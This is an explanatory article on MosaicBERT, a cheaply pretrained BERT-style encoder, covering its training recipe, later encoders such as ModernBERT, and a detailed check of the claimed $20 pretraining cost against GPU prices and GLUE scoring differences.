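# MosaicBERT and the falling cost of pretraining a BERT-quality encoder

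## BERT pretraining and what it cost before MosaicBERT

MosaicBERT is a 2023 version of BERT, a neural network for reading text, that costs far less to train from scratch than the original. Google released BERT in 2018. Programmers use it and its descendants to classify documents, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and to turn text into vectors that a search system can compare. Most download a copy that Google has already trained. Training a new one makes sense mainly for people whose text is unlike the books and encyclopedia articles that Google used. In biology, for example, the standard BERT vocabulary breaks "acetyltransferase" into seven fragments, including "lt" and "sf", as Portes, Trott and colleagues point out in *MosaicBERT*, the blog post that announced the model. A laboratory or small company can fix this by training its own BERT only if it can afford the training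 run.

### How BERT learns

BERT is an encoder, a network that reads a whole text at once, in both directions, and turns it into vectors (lists of numbers). A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000, and gives each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, in a design called the transformer. In each layer, attention mixes some information from all the other tokens into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. The notes that accompany Google's BERT code, now headed *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), show why reading in both directions helps. In "I made a bank deposit", a network that reads only from left to right can use only "I made a" as context for "bank", while BERT can also use "deposit".

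Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT mainly by masked language modelling, in which the network predicts tokens that the training program has hidden. The program picks 15% of the tokens at random. If it picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the network usually receives "my dog is" followed by a blank, and it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to "hairy", so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The program then adjusts all the network's parameters to lower the loss. Because blanks never occur in the text that the finished model will process, one time in ten the program replaces "hairy" with a random word such as "apple" instead of a blank, and one time in ten it leaves "hairy" unchanged. Devlin and colleagues also trained the network on next-sentence prediction,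 in which it predicts whether two passages were adjacent in the original document.

Neither exercise needs human labels, which is why they are used. Devlin and Chang (2018) explained in *Open Sourcing BERT* that most labelled datasets for a particular language task hold only a few thousand to a few hundred thousand examples, too few to teach a large network English. The model is therefore pretrained at length on unlabelled text, then fine-tuned briefly on one labelled task, starting from the pretrained parameters with one small output layer on top. For a task with three possible answers, that layer adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 parameters to a model of 110 million. One pretrained model can serve as the starting point for every task in the BERT paper. Fine-tuning for any of them took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, the accelerator that Google rents out, so nearly all the expense is in pretraining.

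### GLUE

Researchers usually compare encoders on the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), a collection of English tasks, eight of which are relevant here. In MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RTE is a similar task with only 2,500 examples. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In QQP and MRPC, it decides whether two texts mean the same thing, using pairs of questions from the website Quora for QQP and pairs of sentences from online news for MRPC. In STS-B, it grades how similar two sentences are. In SST-2, it decides whether a line from a film review is favourable, and in CoLA, whether a sentence is acceptable English. Devlin and colleagues left out a ninth task, WNLI, because of faults in its construction.

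Each task has a dev set, with labels that researchers can use to score their own models, and a test set, whose labels stay on the GLUE server. BERT-Base, the smaller of the two models in the BERT paper, averaged 79.6 on the test sets, against 75.1 for OpenAI's GPT, a left-to-right model of the same size. The 79.6 counts MNLI twice because MNLI has two test sets; counting each task once gives an average of about 79. Scores on the small tasks are also noisy. According to *Smaller BERT Models*, repeated fine-tuning runs on MRPC from the same pretrained model score between 84% and 88% on the dev set, which is enough to move an eight-task average by half a point.

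### The 2018 run and its price

BERT-Base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues pretrained it on 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Training took one million steps, each a single parameter update on a batch of 256 sequences. Because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, they used sequences of 128 tokens for the first 90% of the steps and 512 tokens for the rest. If the batch stayed at 256 sequences throughout, the model saw about 43 billion tokens. The run took four days on four Cloud TPUs (16 chips in total). Accuracy on MNLI still rose by almost one point between step 500,000 and step one million.

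Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* that the original BERT pretraining run cost $2,074 to $6,912. They applied Google's cloud prices to the hardware and 96-hour training time given in the BERT paper. The low figure assumes preemptible machines, which are cheaper because Google can take them back at any moment, and the high figure assumes on-demand machines. They also estimated a cost of $3,751 to $12,571 for a BERT run that Nvidia had reported, which took 79 hours on 64 V100 GPUs, at $0.74 to $2.48 per GPU per hour.

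The TPU estimate is about four times too high. The upper figure charges $4.50 an hour for each of 16 chips over 96 hours, but Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing* page lists $4.50 as the hourly price of a whole four-chip device. Four devices for 96 hours come to $1,728, or about $518 at the preemptible rate of $1.35. Even these prices are notional, because Google did not let customers link single devices together and sold linked devices on separate terms. Still, the lower total is close to Google's own figure in *Smaller BERT Models*, which recommends pretraining BERT-Base on one preemptible Cloud TPU for about two weeks, at a cost of about $500 in October 2018.

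*The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020), an overview from AI21 Labs, separates the cost of one successful training run from the cost of the whole project, which includes all the work that led to that run. For a 110-million-parameter BERT, it estimates $2,500 at list price for one run and $50,000 for a project that tries two configurations ten times each. Estimates of the cost of pretraining BERT-Base before MosaicBERT therefore range from $500 to $50,000, depending on the source and what it includes. For a single run on Google's hardware, the best-supported range is $500 to $1,700.

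### From RoBERTa to a single GPU

*RoBERTa* (2019), the first major revision of BERT, made training more expensive. Liu, Ott and colleagues at Facebook kept BERT's layers but changed the training recipe. They dropped next-sentence prediction, which raised MNLI accuracy from 84.0 to 84.7 in their tests. They also chose new masks each time a sentence appeared, whereas Google had prepared ten masked copies of the text in advance and reused them, but this change made little difference. Finally, they enlarged the batch. With total computation held fixed, MNLI accuracy was 85.2 after 125,000 steps with batches of about 2,000 sequences, compared with 84.7 after a million steps with batches of 256.

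The larger gains came from training for longer on more text. On BERT's data, the large RoBERTa model scored 89.0 on MNLI against 86.6 for Google's BERT-Large, but it had processed about three times as many sequences. Training on ten times the text for five times as many steps raised its score to 90.2. Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". Their shortest run of the large model used 1,024 V100 GPUs for about a day, which would cost $18,000 to $61,000 at the hourly prices of Strubell and colleagues. RoBERTa contributed to cheaper training by identifying things that later groups could copy or leave out.

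In *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget*, Izsak, Berchansky and Levy (2021) tried to lower the cost of pretraining. They limited it to 24 hours on eight Titan V cards, an older Nvidia GPU with 12 GB of memory. On the same cards, Google's official code would have needed 5.85 days for BERT-Base, even without the final phase on long sequences. Their model, 24hBERT, trained only on sequences of up to 128 tokens and skipped next-sentence prediction. It ran on DeepSpeed, a software package for fast training on several GPUs, and computed output probabilities only for the hidden tokens. Despite the short training time, it had the 24 layers of BERT-Large, because earlier work had found that a big network stopped early tends to beat a small one trained for the same time.

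The settings mattered as much as the software. A 24-hour run reached a loss of 1.717 on unseen text with a batch size of 4,096 and a learning rate (the size of each parameter update) timed to fall to zero at the end of the day. BERT-Base's original settings reached 2.050 in the same time with the same fast software. Izsak and colleagues found the better settings by searching 108 configurations, stopping the unpromising runs after three hours and half of the remaining runs after twelve. The search could have taken up to 81 days on the eight-card machine, so here too the whole project cost many times as much as a single run.

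In the final version of the paper, 24hBERT scores 81.1 on the GLUE test sets, against 81.5 for Google's BERT-Base, and Izsak and colleagues estimate the cost at $50 to $100 a run. Portes and colleagues, however, cite the same paper for a price of $300 to $400. That was the estimate in the first version, which Izsak and colleagues based on cloud prices from April 2021 and lowered when they revised the paper. The run takes 192 GPU-hours in both versions, so the implied price of a GPU-hour fell from between $1.56 and $2.08 to between $0.26 and $0.52. MosaicBERT's $20 is 15 to 20 times cheaper than the old estimate, but only 2.5 to 5 times cheaper than the new one. Portes and colleagues also describe the $300 to $400 as the price of BERT-Large. 24hBERT does have BERT-Large's dimensions, but its score is close to BERT-Base's.

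The scores also changed between versions. In the first version, 24hBERT scored 78.5 and BERT-Base 79.8, and nearly all of the gap came from RTE, a very small dataset on which 24hBERT scored 57.7 and BERT-Base 69.1. The later rise probably came from a change in fine-tuning. Geiping and Goldstein (2022) note in *Cramming* that Izsak and colleagues trained on MNLI before moving to other tasks, and Devlin and colleagues had already found that MNLI data helps a lot on RTE. A GLUE average can evidently shift by two or three points without any change in pretraining.

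Geiping and Goldstein limited pretraining to one GPU for one day. They barred any existing pretrained model, excluded text preparation and fine-tuning from the time limit, and required the same fine-tuning settings for every GLUE task. They tried many published improvements to the transformer, and most made no difference. Larger networks learned more from each token but processed fewer tokens in the day. These effects nearly cancelled, so every variant finished with a loss of about 1.9. Removing the bias terms (constants added to each output) from the attention calculation did help, as did other changes that made each training step faster while leaving the number of parameters almost unchanged.

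After one day of training on an RTX A6000, a workstation card from 2020, the *Cramming* model scored 80.4 on the GLUE dev sets. A standard BERT-Base trained for the same time on the same card scored 73.6, and Google's fully trained BERT-Base scored 81.0. *MosaicBERT* (Nadeem, Sardana and colleagues, 2023) quotes these scores from *Cramming*, but the earlier blog post gave 78.6 rather than 80.4 for the *Cramming* model.

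Dollar prices depend on the year and the vendor, so Geiping and Goldstein compared budgets in floating-point operations (FLOP). They multiplied each machine's peak speed by the length of the run, which gives an upper bound on the arithmetic the hardware did. An exaFLOP is a billion billion operations.

| Run | Hardware | Time | Peak budget (exaFLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, 2018 | 16 TPU chips | 4 days | 680 |
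| RoBERTa, 2019 | 1,024 V100 | 1.25 days | 13,824 |
| 24hBERT, 2021 | 8 Titan V, counted as V100 | 1 day | 86 |
| Cramming, 2022 | 1 RTX 2080 Ti | 1 day | 5 |
| Cramming, 2022 | 1 RTX A6000 | 1 day | 13 |

The table's entry for 2018 looks too high. It implies 123 trillion operations per second for each chip, but *Cloud TPU now offers preemptible pricing and global availability* (Saeta, 2018), the Google post that Devlin and colleagues cite for their hardware, gives 180 trillion for a whole four-chip device. Four such devices over four days come to about 250 exaFLOP. By that figure, 24hBERT had a third of the original compute, rather than the eighth that the table suggests, and the A6000 run had about a nineteenth.

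MosaicML, a company that sold a cloud platform for training neural networks, published MosaicBERT as a blog post in March 2023 and as a paper at the NeurIPS conference later that year. In between, Trott, Portes and colleagues presented it as *RapidBERT* at a workshop of the ICML conference. MosaicML claimed that the model matched the original BERT-Base's average GLUE score of 79.6 after 1.13 hours on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, for roughly $20, although BERT-Base's 2018 score was on the test set and MosaicML's was on the dev set.

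## The MosaicBERT recipe, step by step

### Starting from scratch or from an existing encoder

MosaicBERT starts from random parameters. The alternative is continued pretraining, in which a team downloads an existing encoder and resumes masked language modelling on its own text. Portes and colleagues argued for starting from scratch because models pretrained entirely on specialist text had beaten general models that were only fine-tuned on specialist tasks. That comparison leaves out continued pretraining, which has done better in recent tests.

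Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, compared the two approaches on bug reports, forum posts and similar writing by programmers. They trained each network once from its published parameters and once from random ones, then fine-tuned it on 20 software-engineering tasks. They limited training to 3.3 billion tokens in one comparison and to 6 exaFLOP of computation in the other, which is enough for 11.7 billion tokens with BERT-Base. The table gives average scores in percent.

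| Encoder | Published model | Continued, 3.3B tokens | Scratch, 3.3B tokens | Continued, 6 exaFLOP | Scratch, 6 exaFLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 71.6 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 74.2 | 69.4 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 71.1 | 72.9 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| ModernBERT-base | 70.9 | 73.5 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 71.7 |

Continued pretraining won all six pairings, although most of its gains over the published model were too small to be conclusive. Training BERT-Base from scratch also left it much weaker at general English. With the larger budget, it scored 48.6 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, compared with 57.7 after continued pretraining and 59.3 for the published model.

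The study probably exaggerates the gap. Peña and Herbold used a peak learning rate of 0.00001 in every run, a fiftieth of MosaicBERT's. Updates that small suit an already trained network better than one starting from random values. They also used a single random seed, and even their larger budget is about a quarter of what BERT-Base processed in 2018.

Einarsson (2026), in *Beyond IceBERT*, ran a fairer test on Icelandic, comparing training from scratch with starting from an existing encoder, using the same network shapes, text and learning rates for both. In 170 comparisons at equal amounts of text, starting from an existing encoder was significantly better in 104 and significantly worse in none. On four tasks, an encoder of roughly BERT-Base's size that started from an English model needed an eighth of the Icelandic text to come within the margin of error of one trained from scratch.

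Einarsson's method also weakens the argument that a specialist vocabulary requires pretraining from scratch. He gave the existing encoder a new vocabulary and started each new token's vector at the average of its old fragments' vectors. The vector for "acetyltransferase" could be built the same way from its seven fragments. When he kept the old vocabulary of a multilingual encoder, training took 2.8 times as much computation and the model scored about five points lower on question answering.

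Training from scratch still makes sense where no related encoder exists. MosaicML's download page for the model, *MosaicBERT-Base model* (2023), lists DNABERT-2, a genome classifier, among the projects that adopted the design. Training from scratch may also make sense for very large collections of specialist text. Peña and Herbold cite PubMedBERT, a biomedical encoder that did better when trained this way.

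### Data

MosaicBERT-Base keeps BERT-Base's 12 layers, 768-dimensional vectors and tokenizer. Instead of Wikipedia and books, it trains on C4, a filtered collection of about 365 million English web documents containing 156 billion tokens. Training uses only the first 128 tokens of each document.

The standard run uses 286.72 million documents, or 78.6% of C4, but keeps at most 128 tokens of each. It therefore covers at most 36.7 billion tokens, less than a quarter of the tokens in C4. An average C4 document has about 430 tokens, so truncation discards roughly 70% of the text in the documents used. This loss is acceptable because short sequences save time and English web text is plentiful. A laboratory with a small collection would do better to divide each document into several sequences.

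### Attention

Each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token. The dot product of one token's query and another's key is a score. The softmax function turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much information the token receives from each of the others. A sequence of 128 tokens produces 128 × 128 = 16,384 scores per head.

An ordinary implementation writes all these scores to the GPU's main memory and reads them back for the next operation, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. FlashAttention processes the scores in small blocks that fit in fast on-chip memory and never stores the full table. This saves time and memory without changing the result, apart from rounding.

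Nadeem and colleagues had to modify the FlashAttention code because the version built into PyTorch, the standard training library, did not support their way of representing word order. Their modified version could not apply dropout to attention, so MosaicBERT uses 10% dropout only in the feed-forward layers. Dropout sets a random share of values to zero during training to discourage a network from memorising its examples. Omitting it from attention poses little risk in the standard run, which uses each document at most once.

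To represent word order, the original BERT adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. MosaicBERT replaces these position vectors with attention with linear biases (ALiBi), which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. The weight that token i gives to token j is

softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ − m × |i − j|)

where qᵢ is the query, kⱼ is the key and m is a fixed slope. The formula omits the usual scaling of the dot product. Each head has its own slope, and the slopes form a geometric sequence with ratio 2^(−8/n) for n heads, or about 0.63 for MosaicBERT-Base's 12 heads.

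For "the cat sat down" and a slope of 0.5, ALiBi adds these numbers to the scores:

| Query token | the | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| cat | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| sat | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| down | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the four dot products for "cat" were equal, its weights would be 25% each without ALiBi and 23.5%, 38.7%, 23.5% and 14.3% with it. A head with a slope of 1/256 would leave them almost equal, so some heads concentrate on neighbours while others cover the whole text. The penalty is the same in both directions, so the network can distinguish left from right only through the marker tokens that BERT places at the start and end of each text.

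ALiBi saves time indirectly. Its penalty is defined for any distance, so a model can pretrain on short 128-token sequences, which take less compute, and then process longer ones. MosaicBERT fine-tunes on sequences of up to 256 tokens. In the baseline BERT-Base, pretraining on 128 tokens leaves the vectors for later positions at their random starting values. That could lower the baseline's scores on longer examples, though most GLUE texts are short.

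### Feed-forward layers

In BERT, a feed-forward layer computes GeLU(xW₁)W₂. The matrix W₁ expands a token's vector x from 768 numbers to 3,072. GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, and W₂ reduces the result to 768 numbers again. MosaicBERT uses a gated linear unit, which adds a third matrix, V:

(GeLU(xW₁) ⊗ xV)W₂

The symbol ⊗ means element-by-element multiplication, so each of the 3,072 intermediate values has its own multiplier, which depends on the token. A multiplier near zero shrinks the value to almost nothing.

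The gating is meant to improve quality, but it adds about 50% more arithmetic to these layers. V has 768 × 3,072 = 2.36 million parameters, or 28.3 million across 12 layers. This accounts for nearly all of the growth from 110 million parameters in BERT-Base to 137 million in MosaicBERT-Base. Geiping and Goldstein also used gated units in *Cramming*, but without enlarging the network. The MosaicBERT code combines the multiplications by W₁ and V into one operation. Nadeem and colleagues later found that separate multiplications would have been slightly faster at their batch size.

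Unpadding also saves time in the feed-forward layers. GPUs process texts in rectangular batches, so programs normally pad short texts with meaningless tokens. Three texts of 128, 60 and 40 tokens would occupy 384 positions, 156 of them padding. For the feed-forward layers, MosaicBERT removes the padding and joins the texts into one sequence of 228 tokens, which doesn't change the result. Attention still processes the padding.

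### Precision, masking and vocabulary

LayerNorm rescales each token's vector to keep its values in a steady range. It needs little arithmetic, so its speed depends on how fast the GPU can read the numbers. Training software normally stores these numbers in 32 bits for this step. MosaicBERT instead uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same range but fewer digits of precision, which halves the data to read. Lower precision can make training numerically unstable, but Nadeem and colleagues saw no instability. Both MosaicBERT and the baseline already used bfloat16 for matrix multiplications.

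MosaicBERT selects 30% of the tokens for prediction instead of 15%. A full sequence then provides about 38 predictions instead of 19 without adding training time, although the network has less context for each one. Like RoBERTa, MosaicBERT omits next-sentence prediction.

The last change enlarges the vocabulary from 30,522 to 30,528 entries. The six added entries don't represent any words, but they make the size a multiple of 64, which lets Nvidia's software use a faster routine for matrix multiplication. The baseline in the main comparison also has this change.

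### Optimizer and schedule

The standard run has 70,000 steps, each with a batch of 4,096 sequences, or 512 per GPU. The optimizer is decoupled AdamW, which scales each parameter's update using running averages of its recent gradients and separately shrinks the parameters slightly. Its averaging constants are 0.9 and 0.98, and its weight decay, which controls the shrinking, is 0.00001.

The learning rate rises to 0.0005 over the first 6% of the run (4,200 steps), then falls linearly. It ends at 2% of its peak according to the paper, but at zero according to the blog post and download page. The baseline has the same settings.

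### What each change contributes

Nadeem and colleagues tested four of the changes in ablation experiments, adding each one separately to a standard BERT-Base and training for 70,000 steps.

| Change to BERT-Base | Training time | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm in bfloat16 | Clearly shorter | Slightly higher |
| Gated linear units | Clearly longer | Higher |
| 30% masking | Unchanged | Slightly higher |
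| No attention dropout | Slightly shorter | Slightly higher |

The differences in time are more reliable than those in accuracy, because all the networks started from the same random seed and GLUE averages are noisy. It is also unclear whether gated units are worth the extra training time, since a plain BERT-Base might have gained as much from it. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from these plots. They did not test ALiBi or unpadding separately, and when they removed FlashAttention, they also restored attention dropout.

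MosaicBERT selects its changes to BERT using Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up one part of a training step to that part's share of the total time. If attention takes 20% of each step, even instantaneous attention saves only 20%, and a second improvement to attention has little left to save. The changes therefore target different bottlenecks. FlashAttention reduces memory traffic in attention, bfloat16 reduces it in LayerNorm, and unpadding removes unnecessary arithmetic from the feed-forward layers. The gated units take up some of the time saved.

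### Larger networks and longer sequences

MosaicBERT-Large applies the recipe to a network with 24 layers and 430 million parameters, compared with 340 million for BERT-Large. Both MosaicBERT sizes trained for 178,000 steps, about two passes through C4. The large model overtook the base model only after about 25 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and reached a GLUE average of 85.5 after roughly 50 hours. Even then, the base model's best scores on QQP, SST-2 and MRPC were about as high as the large model's. Izsak and colleagues had chosen 24 layers for 24hBERT, but the smaller network was ahead at MosaicBERT's training budgets.

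The base model's run also ended at about 25 hours, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have kept its lead with more training. The large model may also have been at a disadvantage, since MosaicML developed the recipe on the base model and did not adjust the fine-tuning settings separately for the large one.

Nadeem and colleagues also trained the base model on sequences of up to 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. For the same number of steps, longer sequences gave higher GLUE averages, but each step took longer. For most training times, 128 tokens gave the best results. A run of 178,000 steps at 128 tokens took as long as 70,000 steps at 512 and reached the same GLUE average.

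This result is weak evidence about performance on long documents. GLUE texts are short, and fine-tuning stopped at 256 tokens, so the evaluation barely tested what the models had learned from longer sequences. Padding in the attention layers also slowed the longest runs. Even so, two GLUE tasks, QNLI and STS-B, seemed to benefit from longer sequences.

### What later encoders kept

Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) built ModernBERT, the best-known successor to MosaicBERT, on a revised version of MosaicBERT's code. As they describe in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, they kept FlashAttention, gated units, 30% masking and a vocabulary size divisible by 64. They extended unpadding to the whole network, which was 10–20% faster than earlier unpadding methods. They also packed texts together to fill each sequence, and limited two-thirds of the attention layers to a window of 128 tokens. In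 their tests, the window greatly increased speed without lowering scores.

Their main substitution was rotary position embeddings (RoPE) in place of ALiBi. RoPE rotates each query and key vector by an angle that grows with the token's position. The dot product then depends on the distance between two tokens and on which comes first, whereas ALiBi's penalty depends only on distance. Warner and colleagues chose RoPE for its record in large language models, its support in standard software and the ease of extending it to longer texts. They reported no direct comparison with ALiBi, so the switch is weak evidence that ALiBi performs worse. They also moved LayerNorm to the start of each block, a change that had made no significant difference when Portes and colleagues tried it on MosaicBERT.

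The table compares both models with Einarsson's 2026 Icelandic encoder of similar size, in the version trained from scratch.

| | MosaicBERT-Base | ModernBERT-base | Icelandic base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 137 million | 149 million | 136 million |
| Layers | 12 | 22 | 22 |
| Word order | ALiBi | RoPE | RoPE |
| Masking | 30% | 30% | 30%, then 15% |
| Sequence length | 128 | 1,024, then 8,192 | 1,024, then 8,192 |
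| Vocabulary | 30,528 | 50,368 | 32,768 |
| Training tokens | Up to 37 billion | 2 trillion | 11 billion |

ModernBERT-base averages 88.4 on GLUE, against 84.7 for BERT-Base in the same comparison. It trained on more than 50 times as many tokens as MosaicBERT's standard run, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the design and how much from the data. Pretraining took about 235 hours on eight H100 GPUs, the generation after the A100. Einarsson estimates 4.5 hours on four H100s for the Icelandic model, so the design does not require that much compute.

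ModernBERT's design is now the usual starting point for encoders in individual languages, according to *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish encoder. That model and the encoders in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) go through a phase of next-token prediction before returning to masking. *moBERTo* (2026) presents a Portuguese encoder trained further from ModernBERT's parameters.

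Some encoders of 2026 use neither ALiBi nor RoPE. Znotins (2026), in *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian*, trained three designs, each on 100 billion tokens from the same collection. The best overall was based on DeBERTaV3, a 2021 encoder that computes separate attention scores for content and relative position. It also learns by replaced-token detection, in which a small network replaces some tokens and the encoder predicts whether each token is original. Znotins changed the architecture and the training task together, so it is unclear which helped. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, used the same kind of attention and task, and added a second training task to make the vectors more useful for search. Their English model scored 86.0 on GLUE with only 31 million parameters, after training on about a trillion tokens.

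## How the $20 figure was measured, and how to check it

### The arithmetic

The $20 figure is training time in GPU-hours multiplied by an hourly rental price. MosaicBERT-Base reached a GLUE average of 79.6 after 1.13 hours on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs, or 9.04 GPU-hours, which costs $22.60 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. On eight 40 GB A100s, the same training took 1.28 hours, or 10.24 GPU-hours, which costs $20.48 at $2.00 per GPU-hour. The MosaicBERT abstract gives the time for the 80 GB GPUs but the cost for the 40 GB ones, so multiplying its GPU-hours by the 80 GB rental price gives $22.60 instead of $20.

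The $20 covers only pretraining, not fine-tuning or the earlier work of converting C4 to a format that loads quickly. Fine-tuning is not negligible when measuring a GLUE average. Nadeem and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) 25 times, because they repeated the smaller tasks with several random seeds. Those 25 runs process about 5.5 million examples, compared with roughly 35 million sequences in pretraining. A user with a single task would need much less fine-tuning.

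Adding GPUs shortens the run but makes it more expensive, because a batch of 4,096 sequences split across 64 GPUs gives each one too little work per step to run at full speed. On 64 of the 40 GB GPUs, MosaicBERT reached an average GLUE score of 79.6 in 15.7 minutes, which is nearly 17 GPU-hours, or about $33.

### GPU prices in 2023 and 2026

The $2.50 was roughly what MosaicML charged on its own platform, according to the blog post by Portes and colleagues. That was a mid-range price for the time. The paper's appendix lists mid-2023 prices for an 80 GB A100 of $1.50 an hour at Lambda, a specialist GPU cloud, and $5.00 at Google.

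By 2026, the range of A100 rental prices was wider. *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (Mostafanejad, Saxe and Crawford, 2026) lists Amazon's on-demand price for a machine with eight 80 GB A100s as $27.45 an hour on 3 March, or $3.43 per GPU. On 14 November, the cheapest A100 on Vast.ai, a GPU rental marketplace, cost $0.534 an hour, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*.

| Provider and date | Card | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of reaching 79.6 |
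|---|---|---|---|
| MosaicML, 2023 | 80 GB | $2.50 | $23 |
| MosaicML, 2023 | 40 GB | $2.00 | $20 |
| Lambda, 2023 | 80 GB | $1.50 | $14 |
| Lambda, 2023 | 40 GB | $1.10 | $11 |
| Google, 2023 | 80 GB | $5.00 | $45 |
| Google, 2023 | 40 GB | $2.46 | $25 |
| Amazon, 2023 | 40 GB | $4.10 | $42 |
| Amazon, March 2026 | 80 GB | $3.43 | $31 |
| Vast.ai, November 2026 | Either | $0.53 | $5 |

The Vast.ai figure is the least dependable. It is the price of a single card, which would need at least nine hours to do the work of eight cards, and that price had doubled in a week. Advertised prices can also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual rentals of the newer H100 was $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

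The same run therefore costs anywhere from $5 to $45. The description "nine GPU-hours on an 80 GB A100" will stay accurate for longer than any dollar price.

### What a score of 79.6 means

MosaicBERT's average of 79.6 is on the dev set, while the 79.6 that Devlin and colleagues reported for BERT-Base is on the test set, so the two are not comparable. One figure caption in the MosaicBERT paper mislabels the BERT paper's averages as dev scores.

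Much of the mismatch comes from QQP, the task of spotting duplicate questions. Devlin and colleagues scored it by F1, which gave 71.2. The accuracy of the same model on the same test set is 89.2, as Iandola, Shaw and colleagues (2020), in *SqueezeBERT*, point out. Accuracy is the share of all pairs that the model classifies correctly. F1 leaves out the pairs that the model correctly classifies as different:

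F1 = 2 × duplicates found / (2 × duplicates found + errors)

Out of 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 89.2% means 892 correct answers and 108 errors. An F1 of 71.2% implies that about 134 of the correct answers were duplicates, since (2 × 134) / (2 × 134 + 108) is about 0.71. The other 758 correct answers count towards accuracy but not towards F1.

MosaicBERT's average uses accuracy for QQP, where its models score about 91 or 92 after long training. Changing only the scoring rules moves BERT-Base's average by more than two points. The four rows below describe the same BERT-Base results on the test sets.

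| QQP measure | MRPC measure | MNLI test sets counted | BERT-Base average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | F1 | Two | 79.6 |
| F1 | F1 | One | 79.1 |
| Accuracy | F1 | One | 81.4 |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | One | 80.9 |

The last average appears in *ELECTRA* (2020), the paper that introduced replaced-token detection.

Nadeem and colleagues also gave MosaicBERT an advantage on RTE, MRPC and STS-B by starting from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI. When Izsak and colleagues did the same with Google's BERT-Base, it scored 76.5 on the RTE test set, compared with 66.4 in the BERT paper, and averaged 81.5 overall. They still scored QQP by F1, and substituting an accuracy of 89.2 raises the average to about 83.4. This is approximate because the 89.2 comes from a different fine-tuning run.

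Even that corrected figure is a test score, and dev scores tend to be higher. Researchers choose their fine-tuning settings on the dev sets, and the dev and test sets can also contain different mixes of examples. Iandola and colleagues trained a BERT-Base that averaged 85.1 on the dev sets and about 80.7 on the test sets, using the same eight tasks and the same measures.

*Cramming* gives Google's original BERT-Base a dev score of 81.0, which appears in the MosaicBERT paper's main results table in the same column as MosaicBERT's 79.6. *ELECTRA* gives the original model 82.2, according to the copy of its results in *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* (2024). That is almost certainly a dev score too, since *ELECTRA* reports 80.9 for the test sets. MosaicBERT was therefore still 1.4 to 2.6 points below the original BERT-Base after 1.13 hours, and the gap would probably be larger if both had started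 from MNLI.

The fairest comparison is with MosaicML's baseline BERT-Base, which scored 83.2 after 11.5 hours of training. The baseline used the same text, GPUs, fine-tuning procedure and dev sets as MosaicBERT, so none of these corrections apply.

### The cost at fairer marks

Nadeem and colleagues report how long MosaicBERT-Base took to reach several higher scores. The table shows what that training time costs at MosaicML's 2023 rate and at the two 2026 rates.

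| GLUE average (dev) | Hours on eight 80 GB A100s | At $2.50 | Amazon, March 2026 | Vast.ai, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.6 | 1.13 | $23 | $31 | $5 |
| 82.2 | 2.81 | $56 | $77 | $12 |
| 83.2 | 4.6 | $92 | $126 | $20 |
| 83.4 | 5.27 | $105 | $145 | $23 |

At MosaicML's price, matching BERT-Base therefore cost about $56 by the *ELECTRA* score, $92 by MosaicML's baseline, and $105 by the corrected average from Izsak and colleagues. The *Cramming* score of 81.0 falls between two rows. If GLUE scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, MosaicBERT would have reached it for about $37. The $92 figure has the best support, although it is based on a BERT-Base that MosaicML trained on C4 rather than the one Google released.

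Portes and colleagues chose 82.2 to represent BERT-Large's score and 83.4 to represent RoBERTa-Base's. Both are test averages with QQP scored by F1, so these comparisons have the same fault as the one with BERT-Base. On the dev sets, the paper lists 84.1 for BERT-Large and 86.4 for RoBERTa-Base. MosaicBERT-Base did not reach RoBERTa-Base's dev score even after 178,000 steps. Its best result was 85.4, which combines its best score on each task, possibly from different checkpoints.

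### Reading a cost off a training curve

These times come from curves that Nadeem and colleagues call Pareto curves. They saved checkpoints throughout a long training run, fine-tuned them on GLUE, and plotted each average score against the training time up to that point. Readers can choose a target score and find the training time at which the curve reaches it. The paper calls one model Pareto optimal relative to another if it scores higher at every training time with everything else held fixed.

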